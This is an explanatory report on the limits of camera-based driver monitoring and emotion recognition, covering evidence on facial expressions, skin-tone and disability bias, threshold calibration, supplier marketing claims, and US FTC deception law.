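The voice model predicted reasonably well how excited a speaker would sound to others, but it could not predict how excited the speaker felt. Part of the drop may be because observers rated clips of about 12 seconds, while speakers rated whole two-minute monologues. But the observers' ratings of arousal did not agree with the speakers' either (−0.04), so even a model that reproduced the observers' ratings perfectly would not have predicted how the speakers felt.

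Models did much better when people talked about something that mattered to them. Agreement on valence reached 0.8 on the monologues that a language model rated as most significant to the speaker. A driver shouting down the phone about a family crisis may therefore be fairly easy to read, but ordinary driving offers far fewer such moments.

An overall score can also hide large differences between emotions. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* reviews tutoring-software research in which facial emotion recognition matched students' own reports 75.6% of the time, after the researchers had grouped similar emotions together. Agreement was 84% for happiness and 7% for surprise.

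### How often faces match feelings

Even perfect detection of facial movements would help only if people made the expected face when they had the feeling. Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for this, and *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary for general readers, lists their four criteria. For a scowl to reveal anger, people would have to scowl whenever they are angry (reliability) and rarely at other times (specificity). The pattern would have to hold across studies and populations (generalisability), and researchers would need evidence that the person really was angry (validity).

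The review covered more than 1,000 published findings. Its main figures come from an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, and the averages for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report* quotes Barrett as saying that angry people scowl about 25% of the time. She adds that people also scowl when they are concentrating, as drivers often are.

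*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a later analysis by two of the researchers behind those figures, found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between emotions and their complete predicted expressions. The average rose to 0.23 when partial expressions were also counted, so the result depends on what counts as the predicted face.

Specificity is largely unknown, because most studies do not report how often people make the face without having the feeling. It matters a great deal for a driver. Take 1,000 minutes of driving, 40 of them angry, and suppose that the software detects every scowl. If the driver scowls in 25% of the angry minutes, it finds 10 of the 40. If the driver also scowls in 5% of the other 960 minutes, because of low sun or a difficult junction, it adds 48 false cases:

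10 / (10 + 48) ≈ 17%

Even if the software read every facial expression correctly, it would miss three quarters of the anger, and about five in six of its "angry" labels would be wrong. The share of anger missed follows from Barrett's figure alone, but the share of wrong labels also depends on the 5%, which is an assumption.

Happy people also often don't smile. In two field studies that the review describes, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 judo fighters who had just won a match produced the full smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' reported happiness did. A driver alone in a car has no audience, so their happiness may be even less visible.

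Barrett and colleagues argue that the meaning of a facial movement depends heavily on the person and the situation. "It is not possible to confidently infer happiness from just a smile," they write. They also argue that products sold as emotion recognition actually detect facial movements.

### The case for reading emotion from faces

Other psychologists see a strong link between emotion and facial expression in similar numbers. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, argues that the data from Durán and Fernández-Dols show an association as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. The association is also larger than 76% of the combined effects reported by earlier analyses in personality and social psychology.

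Both sides can be right because they are asking different questions. Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of 0.30 between the strength of a feeling and the strength of the predicted expression. That is good evidence for a theory that emotion and expression are connected, but a weak basis for judging one driver, since differences in feeling account for only about 9% (0.30²) of the differences in expression. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a review of research methods, describes general agreement that some expressions accompany particular emotions more often than they would by chance, but calls the relationship weak and variable.

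A different defence is that the old theory was too simple. In an article published alongside the 2019 review, Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner argued that people express more than 20 emotions through the face, voice and body together, in ways that vary with culture and situation. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* tests a model of this kind on 45,231 reaction videos from North America, Europe and Japan. Its machine-learning analysis identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences.

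This seriously challenges the idea that faces carry little information. It gives less support to products that sort drivers into six or seven categories, an approach both camps consider inadequate. A pattern that is clear across tens of thousands of videos can also be a poor guide to one person's emotion in a given minute.

Developers reply that a car doesn't have to rely on the face. Karas and colleagues recommend combining several signals and considering context. Barrett and colleagues also think facial movements might become informative if researchers measured them together with their context. It is still unclear how much each signal adds.

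In a rare comparison of vehicle motion and skin conductance, Van Elburg and colleagues trained networks to predict how comfortable people felt in a simulated automated car, on a scale from 0 to 10. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within one or two points. On test data, predictions from the car's acceleration alone were correct 62.9% of the time, from skin conductance alone 55.5%, and from both together 65.1%. They also left each person out of the training in turn and tested the networks on that person. Predictions from motion correlated significantly with the ratings of all 14 people, and predictions from skin conductance with those of 11. Adding skin conductance to motion made little difference.

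Context did help, but mostly because many people dislike the same hard braking. Everyone in the experiment also experienced the same recorded rides, so the network's training data already included the accelerations used to test it. Telematics already records hard braking, so an emotion estimate that depends mainly on how the car moves would give an insurer little new information.

Body signals do not identify an emotion either. According to Barrett and colleagues, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry. Van Elburg and colleagues say it responds similarly to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and a heavy workload. A change in skin conductance can suggest that something has happened to a driver, but not which feeling resulted.

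### Tests in cars and simulators

Van Elburg and colleagues put 32 people in a moving simulator that reproduced rides from a test track. A webcam filmed their faces while they turned a knob throughout each ride to show how comfortable they were. These ratings served as the ground truth, and they fell most on the ride in which the car cornered and braked sharply as a pedestrian crossed.

The researchers analysed 24 of the 32. They excluded the other eight because their ratings were inconsistent or the software could not read their expressions reliably, for reasons that included glasses, looking down and skin tone. Of the 24, 15 showed no detectable facial reaction. Among the other nine, eight showed a happy expression and four showed surprise. Fear was never the dominant emotion and made up 0.19% of the network's total scores.

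The network had not been trained on any of the 24 participants, just as the software in a new car would not have been trained on its driver. The researchers also watched the videos and found no visible reaction that the network had missed. The participants' faces did not show their discomfort, so better software would not have helped much. However, many participants enjoyed the ride and nobody was in danger, so the experiment produced unease more than terror. A real near miss might produce clearer expressions.

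Familiarity with the ride further weakened people's facial reactions. Each person took the ride twice, and only one showed the same reaction with the same intensity both times. Their comfort ratings, however, were quite consistent between the two rides.

In *Beyond Overt Reactions*, a study by Carnegie Mellon University and BMW, Ngo, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler feelings. Thirty people played a word game in a simulated self-driving car while its assistant mishandled music requests. To cause surprise, it played an artist with a similar name to the requested one. To cause confusion, it played an unrelated artist, and to cause frustration, it kept switching to radio channels without music. Participants rated each episode from 1 to 7 for how unexpected, confusing and frustrating it was.

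The ratings broadly confirmed that the method worked, although people found the frustrating episodes as confusing as the confusing ones. Software that measures action units found average differences between the three conditions, particularly in blinking, eyelid tightening and movements around the mouth. Some people reacted little or not at all. Ngo and colleagues see this as a basis for a detector but did not train one, so their results don't show how accurate it would be for people outside its training data. They also screened many measurements, several for each action unit and head angle, so a few differences could be due to chance.

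Smiles were an unreliable sign of happiness in both experiments. Ngo and colleagues note that people may smile when they are frustrated, and most of the visible reactions to the sharp braking in the other simulator were smiles. A car that logged these moments as happiness would have recorded the opposite of what its passengers reported.

Speech is another likely source of error. In Ngo and colleagues' study, parted lips distinguished rest, correct behaviour and unexpected behaviour more consistently than any other feature. But participants did nothing at rest and gave voice commands in many of the other episodes. In the frustrating version of the food-ordering task, the assistant repeatedly asked them to try again. Some mouth movements that look like emotion may therefore come from talking, and singing along to the radio moves the same muscles. To separate speech from emotion, researchers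 would have to compare people saying the same words in different moods.

Camera position also matters. Ngo and colleagues filmed from the steering wheel, the rear-view mirror and the left A-pillar, but analysed only the steering wheel footage because the other two views hid parts of the face. About a third of driver monitoring cameras are at the mirror or on an A-pillar, according to the figures given earlier.

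Yang and colleagues report that combining colour and infrared video, sound and dialogue improves recognition in varied light and noise, which could help in a dark or noisy cabin. But the emotions in their clips are performed. Barrett and colleagues found that people asked to show an emotion make the expression conventionally associated with it much more consistently than people who are feeling it. A classifier that scores well on performed emotions can therefore do badly on drivers.

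*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 kinds of emotion. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity.

None of these three in-car projects filmed anyone driving. Two used simulated automated cars and the third used parked cars, so they cannot give an error rate for someone driving in traffic, who has to look around, squint and concentrate.

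### Differences by skin tone and race

The evidence on skin tone is more limited for emotion recognition than for drowsiness detection. *TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) tested a small network on AffectNet, a widely used collection of labelled internet photographs. It grouped the faces by measured skin tone and reported gaps between groups of up to 8 points in F1 and 11 points in recall, the share of faces labelled with an emotion that the network identified correctly.

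Averaged over the eight labels, the network's recall was highest for the darkest-skinned group, at about 50%, compared with about 41% for the lightest and 39% for the group in between. The pattern varied by emotion. The network recognised 67% of angry faces in the darkest group and 41% in the lightest, but 20% of surprised faces in the darkest group and 49% in the lightest.

Little of this is reliable, because the darkest group had only 52 of the 2,864 test images, fewer than seven per label on average, and the network's overall accuracy was 40%. The F1 gap also depended on how skin tone was measured. It was 5 points with a common formula based on lightness and yellowness, and 8 with one that also took account of hue. The clearest finding is that only about 2% of the pictures showed people with the darkest skin, and that adding altered copies of underrepresented images to the training set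 did not make the results fairer.

Such a test can also miss a bias. If the people who labelled the photographs tended to see anger in Black people who were not angry, a network that copied their labels would score well and look fair. Researchers would need the subjects' own reports of what they felt to detect this, and collections of internet photographs do not include them.

Cabanas and colleagues cite the much larger gap in *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which commercial systems misidentified the gender of 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These figures do not directly measure errors in recognising emotion. The in-car evidence is only suggestive; for example, skin tone played a role in van Elburg and colleagues' exclusions. Ngo and colleagues describe their participants as white, Asian and Middle Eastern, so their study cannot show how well the method works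 for Black drivers. Differences in the shape or movement of a face, including those caused by disability, are a separate problem that tests by skin tone do not cover.

### Whether an inferred emotion predicts crashes

An insurer or safety engineer could accept these errors if the labels still identified dangerous driving. For that to happen, the emotion has to make crashes more likely, and the software's label has to correlate with the emotion.

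Emotion plausibly affects driving. Karas and colleagues write that negative states such as road rage can be dangerous. Van Elburg and colleagues cite an experiment in which driving performance dropped when people rated their emotions as extremely positive or negative. If that is right, software that treats happiness as safe and anger as risky is too simple. However, the experiment measured performance on a driving task and relied on people's own ratings, so it does not show that a label from a cabin camera predicts crashes.

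Errors in the labels would also make any real effect of anger on crash risk look smaller. The earlier example of 1,000 minutes of driving can show this, assuming that anger doubles the risk of a crash and scowling makes no difference by itself. The driver really is angry in 17% of the 58 minutes that the software labels as angry, so the average risk in them is 1.17 times that of a calm minute. The driver is also angry in 30 of the other 942 minutes, or about 3%, so their average risk is 1.03 times that of a calm minute. The labelled minutes are therefore only about 14% riskier than the rest, although anger itself raises the risk by 100%. In most of the minutes counted against the driver, the driver would be calm and squinting at the road.

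## Why disabled drivers are misread

Monitoring software compares drivers with the faces and movements its developers treated as normal. It can mistake a drooping eyelid for sleep, a misaligned eye for distraction, or a mouth that doesn't lift for a bad mood, even when the feature is permanent. Licensing authorities check whether people can see well enough and control a car. Neither ability depends on facial symmetry, so many people with such features hold a licence and drive safely. Some conditions that cause these features can also impair driving. Parkinson's disease slows movement, for instance, and a stroke can remove part of the field of vision. A false drowsiness warning can't establish that a driver is impaired in these ways, though a medical or driving assessment can.

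### Which measurement each condition disturbs

Facial palsy is weakness or paralysis of the facial muscles, usually on one side. Bell's palsy is a common form that comes on suddenly. Moebius syndrome is a rare condition, present from birth, that affects the muscles of the face and eyes. The errors in the table follow from how the software works, and the last column gives the best evidence for each.

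| Condition | Measurement | Likely error | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drooping eyelid (ptosis) | Eyelid opening | An open eye counts as closed | Carmakers' warnings about narrowed eyes |
| Squint or artificial eye | Gaze | The software combines two eyes that point in different directions | Carmakers' warnings about eye patches |
| Nystagmus (involuntary eye movements) | Gaze | A steady gaze seems to wander | No test |
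| Stiff neck or fixed head tilt | Head angle | The driver seems to look the wrong way, or mirror checks go unseen | Poorer results on turned heads |
| Tremor | Head angle | Readings become unstable | A carmaker's warning about head shaking |
| Facial palsy | Eyelids and expression | Landmarks land in the wrong place, and a smile scores as negative | Tests of face software on patients |
| Parkinson's disease | Blinking and expression | The face scores as blank or unhappy | Clinical findings |
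| Moebius syndrome or stroke | Expression | The software misses a feeling or mislabels it | Researchers' predictions |
| Autism | Emotion label | The expected expression is absent or brief | Clinical findings |
| Deafness | Pattern of glances | Extra mirror checks count as distraction | No test |

Carmakers acknowledge some of these problems. Kia's *Limitations of Forward Attention Warning* says the system "may not operate properly or may operate unexpectedly" if the driver wears an eye patch, winks, shakes their head or narrows their eyes while laughing. It also lists drivers who are too tall or too short, and a grip on the steering wheel that blocks the camera. The last could affect someone who steers with one hand using a knob fixed to the rim. Nissan's manual for the 2025 Leaf also mentions eye patches and narrowed eyes. Most of these conditions are brief for most people, but a driver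 with one eye or a drooping eyelid has conditions like these on every journey.

Facial palsy can distort eyelid measurements, making a driver seem more or less drowsy than they are. A sagging brow can narrow the eye, as it does for Ruth, the imaginary driver with partial facial paralysis. The palsy can also stop the lid from closing, so one eye stays partly open when the driver falls asleep. Software that averages both eyes might then fail to detect the sleep.

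An artificial eye can also make the system miss real distraction. Suppose a driver looks 35 degrees down at the central screen, inside the EU's distraction zone. If the artificial eye turns only 10 degrees and the software averages the two, it records 22.5 degrees, which is outside the zone, and no warning sounds. If a driver has a squint that turns one eye downwards, the same averaging could trigger a warning while they are watching the road.

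Head position affects gaze and eyelid measurements too. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) found that its software tolerated small head rotations but became less reliable when the driver turned far enough to hide landmarks near the eyes. A driver whose neck is fixed at an angle may always be in that position. A driver with a stiff neck may check the mirrors by moving only their eyes, and software that relies on head angle cannot detect this.

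Autism poses a different problem, because the camera may measure the face accurately. Dincer and Crawford (2022), in *Comments of the Knowing Machines Research Project*, a submission to the US Federal Trade Commission, cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Trevisan, Hoskyn and Birmingham. It found that autistic participants made facial expressions less often and for less time, and that other people found those expressions more ambiguous. A classifier misreads autistic drivers when it applies a rule it learned from non-autistic people. Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, expect the same failure in software that infers emotion from the rhythm and pitch of the voice.

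Deaf drivers' faces may look no different from other drivers', but they may sensibly check their mirrors more often because they may not hear a siren or a horn. The EU's distraction timer runs only while the driver looks down into Area 3, so it would not count most of these checks. A system that adds up every glance away from the windscreen might count them, but no published study seems to have tested whether any car does so.

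### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to report a driver monitoring system's error rates for disabled drivers. The audit by ALFIE did not cover disability. The closest trait it tested was wearing glasses, and drivers who wore them got significantly worse results in 9 of 12 combinations of model and image type. This shows how much the software depends on a clear view of the eyes, but it doesn't measure how the software performs on drivers with a squint or a drooping eyelid. Euro NCAP's requirements also exclude eyelids that open less than 6 millimetres.

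The best evidence comes from tests of general face analysis on people with facial palsy. *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy* (Guarin, Yunusova and colleagues, 2019) tested a popular program that places 68 landmarks on a face and had been trained on 11,500 photographs of healthy people. The researchers compared the program's points with positions that three clinicians had marked by hand, for ten patients and ten healthy people, each making eight expressions. They divided the error by the distance between the eyes to adjust for the size of the face in the picture. The average error was about 21% larger for patients (8.56) than for healthy people (7.09).

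Guarin and colleagues then retrained the program on 1,440 photographs of 180 other patients. The error for patients fell to 6.03, no worse than for healthy people. All the patients' photographs came from one clinic, with good lighting and similar poses, which probably helped. But the error for healthy people, who were photographed making the same expressions, hardly fell, so familiarity with the setting is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The clearest mistakes in the published examples are around the lips and the outline of the face. The study gives no separate error for the eyelids, which matter most for detecting drowsiness.

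Emotion labels are affected much more. In *Towards Facial Gesture Recognition in Photographs of Patients with Facial Palsy*, Xu and colleagues tested emotion recognition on pictures of 45 patients showing six basic emotions. Accuracy was 23.89% before training on patients' faces, compared with about 17% for guessing among six equally common emotions. After training it was 66.58%, ranging from 72% for mild palsy to 62% for severe palsy. More suitable data therefore solved much of the problem, but a third of the labels were still wrong.

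One test used software from a company that now supplies carmakers. Dusseldorp, Guarin and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Spontaneity Assessment after Smile Reanimation*, showed funny videos to nine people without facial palsy and 39 patients whose surgeons had rebuilt their smile with a transplanted muscle. They scored the smiles with Affdex, a program from Affectiva. The median smile of the people without palsy scored 100% for joy and 0% for negative emotion. The patients' results depended on which nerve drove the new muscle:

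| Nerve supply | Joy (median) | Negative emotion (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Graft from the healthy side of the face | 82% | 0% |
| Nerve to a chewing muscle | 0% | 48% |
| Both | 10% | 24% |

The surgeons wanted to know how natural a smile looked, and a low score may be useful for that. In a car, the same score would misrepresent someone who was probably amused. The study doesn't settle how the current in-car software would perform, since Affdex may have changed and these patients had unusual surgery. *Measuring facial mimicry*, which compares Affdex with electrodes over the facial muscles, discusses evidence that the software has trouble with faint expressions even in healthy people.

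Greater symmetry may not help much either. In *Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Symmetry and Emotions in Facial Palsy Patients*, Müller, Zeier and colleagues (2025) gave 11 patients botulinum toxin injections to relax overactive muscles. Their faces moved more evenly afterwards, and they reported better social well-being. But their scores on FaceReader, another commercial program, did not change significantly for any of seven emotions. Müller and colleagues suggest that the injections reduced facial activity, which the program scores. With so few patients and no control group, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement.

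### What clinical research adds

The evidence on Parkinson's disease is more about how it affects the face than about how software reads it. *Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* reports that up to 92% of people with the disease have hypomimia, or reduced facial expression. Its signs include less blinking, less spontaneous smiling and lips that stay parted at rest, according to *Interaction- and asymmetry-aware facial blendshape analysis for objective quantification of Parkinsonian hypomimia*. A cabin camera can measure each of these signs. Parted lips were the most consistent signal in the BMW simulator study, so software could mistake a mouth that is always slightly open for a reaction.

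People can feel emotions that their faces don't show. *Abnormal Emotional Processing and Emotional Experience* compared 16 patients with facial nerve paralysis with 17 healthy people and found that the patients rated pleasant pictures more positively. The study was small and used pictures in a laboratory, but its result is the opposite of what an emotion recognition system would infer from the patients' faces.

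People make the same mistakes as the software. In *Facial emotion expressivity in patients with Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease*, raters with normal emotion recognition identified patients' expressions less accurately than those of healthy people. *Facial Emotion Recognition in Patients with Post-Paralytic Facial Synkinesis* cites research in which people attributed negative emotions to patients with facial palsy even when the patients were smiling. Adding photographs of disabled people to the training data would therefore not be enough if strangers labelled the emotions. As with skin tone, the people in the photographs would have to provide the labels themselves.

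### The complaints about small eyes in China

The best-documented case of a car misjudging a driver because of their face involves eye shape, not disability. In July 2022, a Chinese blogger, DerekTLM, complained that his Xpeng car kept warning him for being sleepy or distracted when he simply had small eyes. Ptosis, a drooping of the upper eyelid, disrupts the same measurement.

The Xpeng driver also complained about a lower safety score. Notebookcheck's *Small-eyed electric car drivers suffer safety score deductions* reports that on 26 June the car deducted two points from his score of 100 for "prolonged distraction" and one more for "frequent distraction", rather than for sleeping. Shine's *Small eyes do not mean I am a bad driver!* describes a second blogger, Chang Yan, whose eyes are so small that the software often classified them as closed. According to Yicai Global, he reported similar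 trouble with General Motors, Nio and Voyah cars, one of which blew cold air at him in winter to keep him awake.

The score controlled access to assisted driving, not insurance. When Xpeng opened a trial version to all users, CnEVPost (2021) reported that drivers who lost all 100 points had to retake a safety test. Drivers with more than 90 points got early access to test versions of new software. If DerekTLM had started with a full score, losing three points would have left him with 97, although he could have lost more through repeated deductions.

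These reports are reliable enough to show that the problem occurred. Xpeng's chief executive replied to the post within about two hours, and the company said it was dealing with the complaint. An engineer at another carmaker told Yicai Global that the systems had probably failed to recognise some types of face. But the coverage is based largely on two bloggers' accounts, and nobody published a test of the cars. OECD's *AI Driver Monitoring Systems Misclassify Drivers with Small Eyes as Drowsy* (2022) lists the case in a database of AI incidents, but its AI-generated summary, which mentions "several drivers", draws on news coverage and does not independently confirm the problem.

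Individual reports need some caution because drivers can be wrong about why an alarm sounded. In *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, Teoh and Cicchino (2025) surveyed 3,475 American owners for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers. Owners did experience some false alarms, but misunderstandings about what should set off a distraction alert seem to have distorted their impression. Chang Yan's account is more persuasive than a complaint about one car because he had the same trouble in several makes.

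### A threshold fitted to the driver

A driver with ptosis might have an eye aspect ratio of 0.18 with the eye open. If the car counts anything below 0.20 as closed, it would record the eye as closed in every frame, and PERCLOS would be 100% even when the driver was wide awake. It would still be 100% if the driver fell asleep, so the alarm would give false warnings and couldn't detect real drowsiness.

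Now let the car learn the driver's own range, and suppose that the fully closed eye gives 0.04. Midway between the two, the threshold is:

(0.18 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.11

The open eye is now above the threshold, and a blink still falls below it. With 15 blinks of six frames each, the eye counts as closed in 90 of 1,800 frames, so PERCLOS is 5%, the same as for any other driver who blinks that often.

The repair leaves less room for error for a driver with ptosis. If the eye is 30 pixels wide in the image, this driver's open lid gap of 5.4 pixels counts as closed once it shrinks by 2.1 pixels. For a driver whose ratio runs from 0.30 with the eye open to 0.04 with it closed, the midpoint is 0.17 and the gap has to shrink by 3.9 pixels. A landmark error just over half as large can therefore make the system misread the open eye of the driver with ptosis as closed, and the tests on patients with facial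 palsy suggest that some disabled drivers will also have more badly placed landmarks.

Calibrating the alarm limit rather than the eye classifier can disable the alarm. *Journey tracker* leaves its classifier unchanged and adjusts the number of closed-eye detections it tolerates. During the first ten minutes of a trip, it counts detections in ten-second segments and takes the highest count as the driver's limit. Suppose its classifier mistook the ptosis driver's open eyes for closed in every frame. At 30 frames a second, the limit would be 300, the maximum possible in ten seconds, so the count could never exceed it and the driver would get no closed-eye alarms, false or real.

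The method also assumes that drivers are alert for the first ten minutes. *Tests of a New Drowsiness Characterization and Monitoring System* notes that sleep disorders and medication can leave people drowsy at any hour, sometimes all day. Calibrating once, when the driver says they are rested, would be safer than calibrating at the start of each trip.

Some conditions give a monitoring system no stable baseline to learn. In myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, the eyelids often droop more as the day goes on, so a threshold set in the morning may fail by evening. Guo and colleagues note that a person's tremor can change within a day depending on when they take medication. With nystagmus, the eyes keep moving however long the car records them. A constant squint is easier to account for, because the car could learn the angle between the eyes or track only the eye the driver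 sees with.

If a driver has one eye that can't close, the software would have to judge the healthy eye alone. Suppose a driver with facial palsy falls asleep, and the ratio is 0.04 in the healthy eye and 0.20 in the other. The average is 0.12, just above the calibrated threshold of 0.11, so software that averages the two would count the sleeping driver's eyes as open.

Calibration helps least with emotion recognition. Recording Ruth's face at rest might stop the car from labelling her as sad all day. But that recording doesn't show that her half-smile means what other people's full smiles mean, or that an autistic driver may be happy without smiling. To interpret a driver's expressions correctly, the system would need many examples of them, each labelled with the driver's own account of the feeling.

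### When most alerts are wrong

A driver need not be misread in every frame for the alerts to become worthless. Take the earlier example of 1,000 five-minute stretches, 10 of them drowsy, and a system that detects 90% of drowsy stretches. If it wrongly sounds in 10% of the alert stretches, it gives 9 correct alerts and 99 false ones:

9 / (9 + 99) ≈ 8%

The driver hears a false alarm about every 50 minutes. In the extreme case, the driver with ptosis and the fixed threshold, every stretch of driving triggers an alert, and only 1% of the alerts are right because the driver is drowsy in 1% of the stretches.

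A high false alarm rate among disabled drivers may not show up in a product's overall results. If 1% of drivers have a false alarm rate of 10% and the rest have 2%, the average is 2.08%, and a developer who looks only at the average would see almost nothing wrong. The 10% is invented, since no one has published a false alarm rate for disabled drivers.

### Other remedies and their costs

Software could report that it cannot assess the driver instead of guessing. Some cars already do this when the camera's view is poor. The Nissan manual describes a message that driver monitoring is unavailable because the camera cannot detect a face, and lists causes such as sunlight, a hand in front of the face or an awkward posture. Monitoring resumes when the cause goes away. An artificial eye or a paralysed cheek would not go away, and the software may misinterpret such a face even when the camera captures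 it clearly. The system would have to detect that its measurements were unreliable, for example because the readings for the two eyes persistently differed.

An "unable to assess" output is accurate, but it leaves the driver without protection and perhaps without features that depend on monitoring, such as hands-free driving. Someone could also later read the gaps in the record as evidence that the driver covered the camera. The record would need to keep "unable to assess" separate from both "attentive" and "inattentive".

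Drivers can also switch the warnings off, though often not for long. According to Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, drivers can disable the alerts for the current drive, but they come back at the start of the next one. Someone who commutes by car 250 days a year would have to disable them 500 times. A permanent setting would be better for a driver whom the software always misreads, but it would also let tired drivers silence a warning they need. In the Subaru survey, IIHS found that 4% of drivers had turned the system off in their profile settings, mainly because it was annoying and gave too many alerts.

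Disabled drivers who switch off a bad monitoring system go without protection that a better one could provide, and some of them have more to gain from a working system than most people. A driver who has a sleep disorder or takes a sedating medicine may become drowsy in the middle of the day, when others would not expect it. TRL reports that police in Great Britain recorded fatigue as a factor in 3.3% of fatal collisions and distraction in 6.4%, and considers both figures almost certainly too low.

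Testing with disabled drivers would show which cars need these workarounds. Guo and colleagues warn that developers may treat people with rare conditions as outliers even when the data include them, so a few disabled participants in a general sample would not be enough. Small test groups also leave the error rate uncertain. If a carmaker tests ten drivers with ptosis and its system misreads none of them, the system could still misread as many as 26% of such drivers, because a sample of ten would miss a problem that common about 5% of the time. With 60 drivers and no failures, the limit falls to about 5%. Sixty drivers is a modest number for a company that sells hundreds of thousands of cars, and the retraining experiment with 180 patients suggests that a fix may not need enormous amounts of data.

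All of these remedies raise the question of what the driver has to reveal. Dincer and Crawford fear that people whose faces move differently will have to disclose a disability to employers and others to avoid being misread. They also imagine an older driver who feels obliged to move her face in particular ways to keep her car from recording fatigue and her insurer from raising her premium. Neither case is documented, but a lorry driver whose manager keeps receiving drowsiness alerts would have an obvious reason to explain a medical condition, even if the employer had no right to know about it.

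Calibration inside the car avoids much of this, because the software needs the number 0.11 and not the diagnosis. If the number stays in the car, nobody else learns anything. Detailed measurements of the face are more revealing. *Automated video-based assessment of facial bradykinesia in de-novo Parkinson's disease* distinguished people with early Parkinson's from healthy people with 78.3% accuracy by measuring how their faces moved on video, but wrongly flagged about 22% of the healthy people. A carmaker that collected such measurements to make its system fairer and then shared them could disclose an illness the driver had kept private, or suggest one the driver did not have.

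## What companies claim for these systems, and how US deception law judges the claims

Most buyers can't test a driver monitoring system themselves, so they rely on the seller's claims. In the United States, the main federal check on those claims is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. Section 5 sets no minimum accuracy for a cabin camera, but it requires companies to have evidence for their claims, so the evidence a company needs depends on how it words them. For example, a company might have evidence that its software detects closed eyes but not that it can identify how the driver feels.

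### What the suppliers say

Doerfler and Stark, in *Legitimating Emotion Tracking Technologies in Driver Monitoring Systems* (2024), studied how three suppliers justify emotion recognition in cars. Cerence, an American company, makes voice assistants for cars. Affectiva, an emotion recognition specialist, grew out of research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its owner, Smart Eye, started in eye tracking. The researchers collected 11 patents, four from Cerence and seven from Affectiva, along with ten technical papers, investor documents, advertisements and web pages. They found no public patents from Smart Eye. They sorted the arguments in these documents by type, such as appeals to safety, science or custom.

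Smart Eye announced its purchase of Affectiva in May 2021, not in 2019 as Doerfler and Stark write, so Affectiva was still an independent company at the time of the 2019 and 2020 patents they quote.

Safety was the most common argument. Smart Eye wrote that "every 24 seconds a human life is lost in traffic", which comes to about 1.3 million deaths a year. That figure covers all road deaths, including those caused by speeding, alcohol and bad roads, so it is little help in estimating how many lives detecting a driver's mood could save. The suppliers also promised to combat drowsiness and distraction, which, as Doerfler and Stark point out, have little to do with emotion. When a company sells all of these functions as one product, it can use evidence that tired drivers crash to help sell emotion recognition.

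One Cerence patent proposes keeping a sleepy driver engaged with undemanding conversation, such as jokes. Doerfler and Stark found no suggestion in the documents they reviewed that people should sometimes not drive.

The second most common argument was personalisation. Smart Eye described adjusting the temperature, lighting, seats and entertainment as the occupants' emotions changed, and Cerence compared a car equipped with its products to a cinema, a meeting room and a lounge. A wrong guess about emotion does little harm if it only changes the lighting, but Doerfler and Stark note that personalised features could distract the driver, which weakens the safety argument. Cerence pitched productivity to fleet owners, offering them a live digital copy of each vehicle that would include data on the driver's behaviour.

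The patents go further than the advertisements. One from Affectiva lists mental states and behaviours that a system might infer from camera images, from "alert" and "drowsy" to "exhibiting antisocial behaviour". Another describes a personal profile that could include the driver's marital status, religion, race and citizenship. Companies draft patents broadly to cover future versions of an invention, so these lists don't show what any car does. Doerfler and Stark read the patents partly as speculative fiction. A patent would also usually be weak evidence of deception, because customers seldom see it before they buy.

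The suppliers often cited the amount of data they had as evidence that their systems were accurate. Smart Eye's 2021 annual report mentions 12 million face videos from over 90 countries and over 40,000 hours of driving recordings from more than 6,000 people. Doerfler and Stark object that this treats the quantity of data as accuracy. They are right, because a network trained on onlookers' labels can only learn how faces look to onlookers, even from 12 million videos.

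A large collection may also contain very few people with a rare condition. If one driver in 1,000 has a particular facial condition, a random sample of 6,000 would include about six drivers with it. Even if the system misread none of those six, it could misread as many as 39% of all drivers with the condition, by the same calculation that gave 26% for a sample of ten.

Doerfler and Stark call the suppliers' accuracy arguments "potentially spurious", but they analysed language and did not test any software. Suppliers may also give carmakers better evidence in private than they put in a brochure. The study is good evidence of what these companies chose to emphasise in public while psychologists were openly disputing the theory behind the products.

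Smart Eye's driver monitoring page still advertises the reading of "mood, emotions and reactions". Some larger technology companies have been more cautious with similar products outside cars, as Dincer and Crawford described in 2022. Microsoft withdrew its emotion recognition service from general customers that June, citing the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are. It kept the feature in an app that describes their surroundings to people with impaired vision. Google reviewed its own service in 2021 and kept the four emotions it already offered, but decided not to add more.

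Amazon kept eight emotional states but warned that a label "is not a determination of the person's internal emotional state". But its website suggested that shops could use the service to track shoppers' emotional states over time. A customer who read both could reasonably have been confused about what Amazon was selling.

### The test for deception

The FTC has used the same test for deception since 1984, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). A company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer on a material point, meaning one likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC doesn't have to show that the claim deceived anyone, as the media advocacy group Free Press (2026) acknowledges in comments to the agency.

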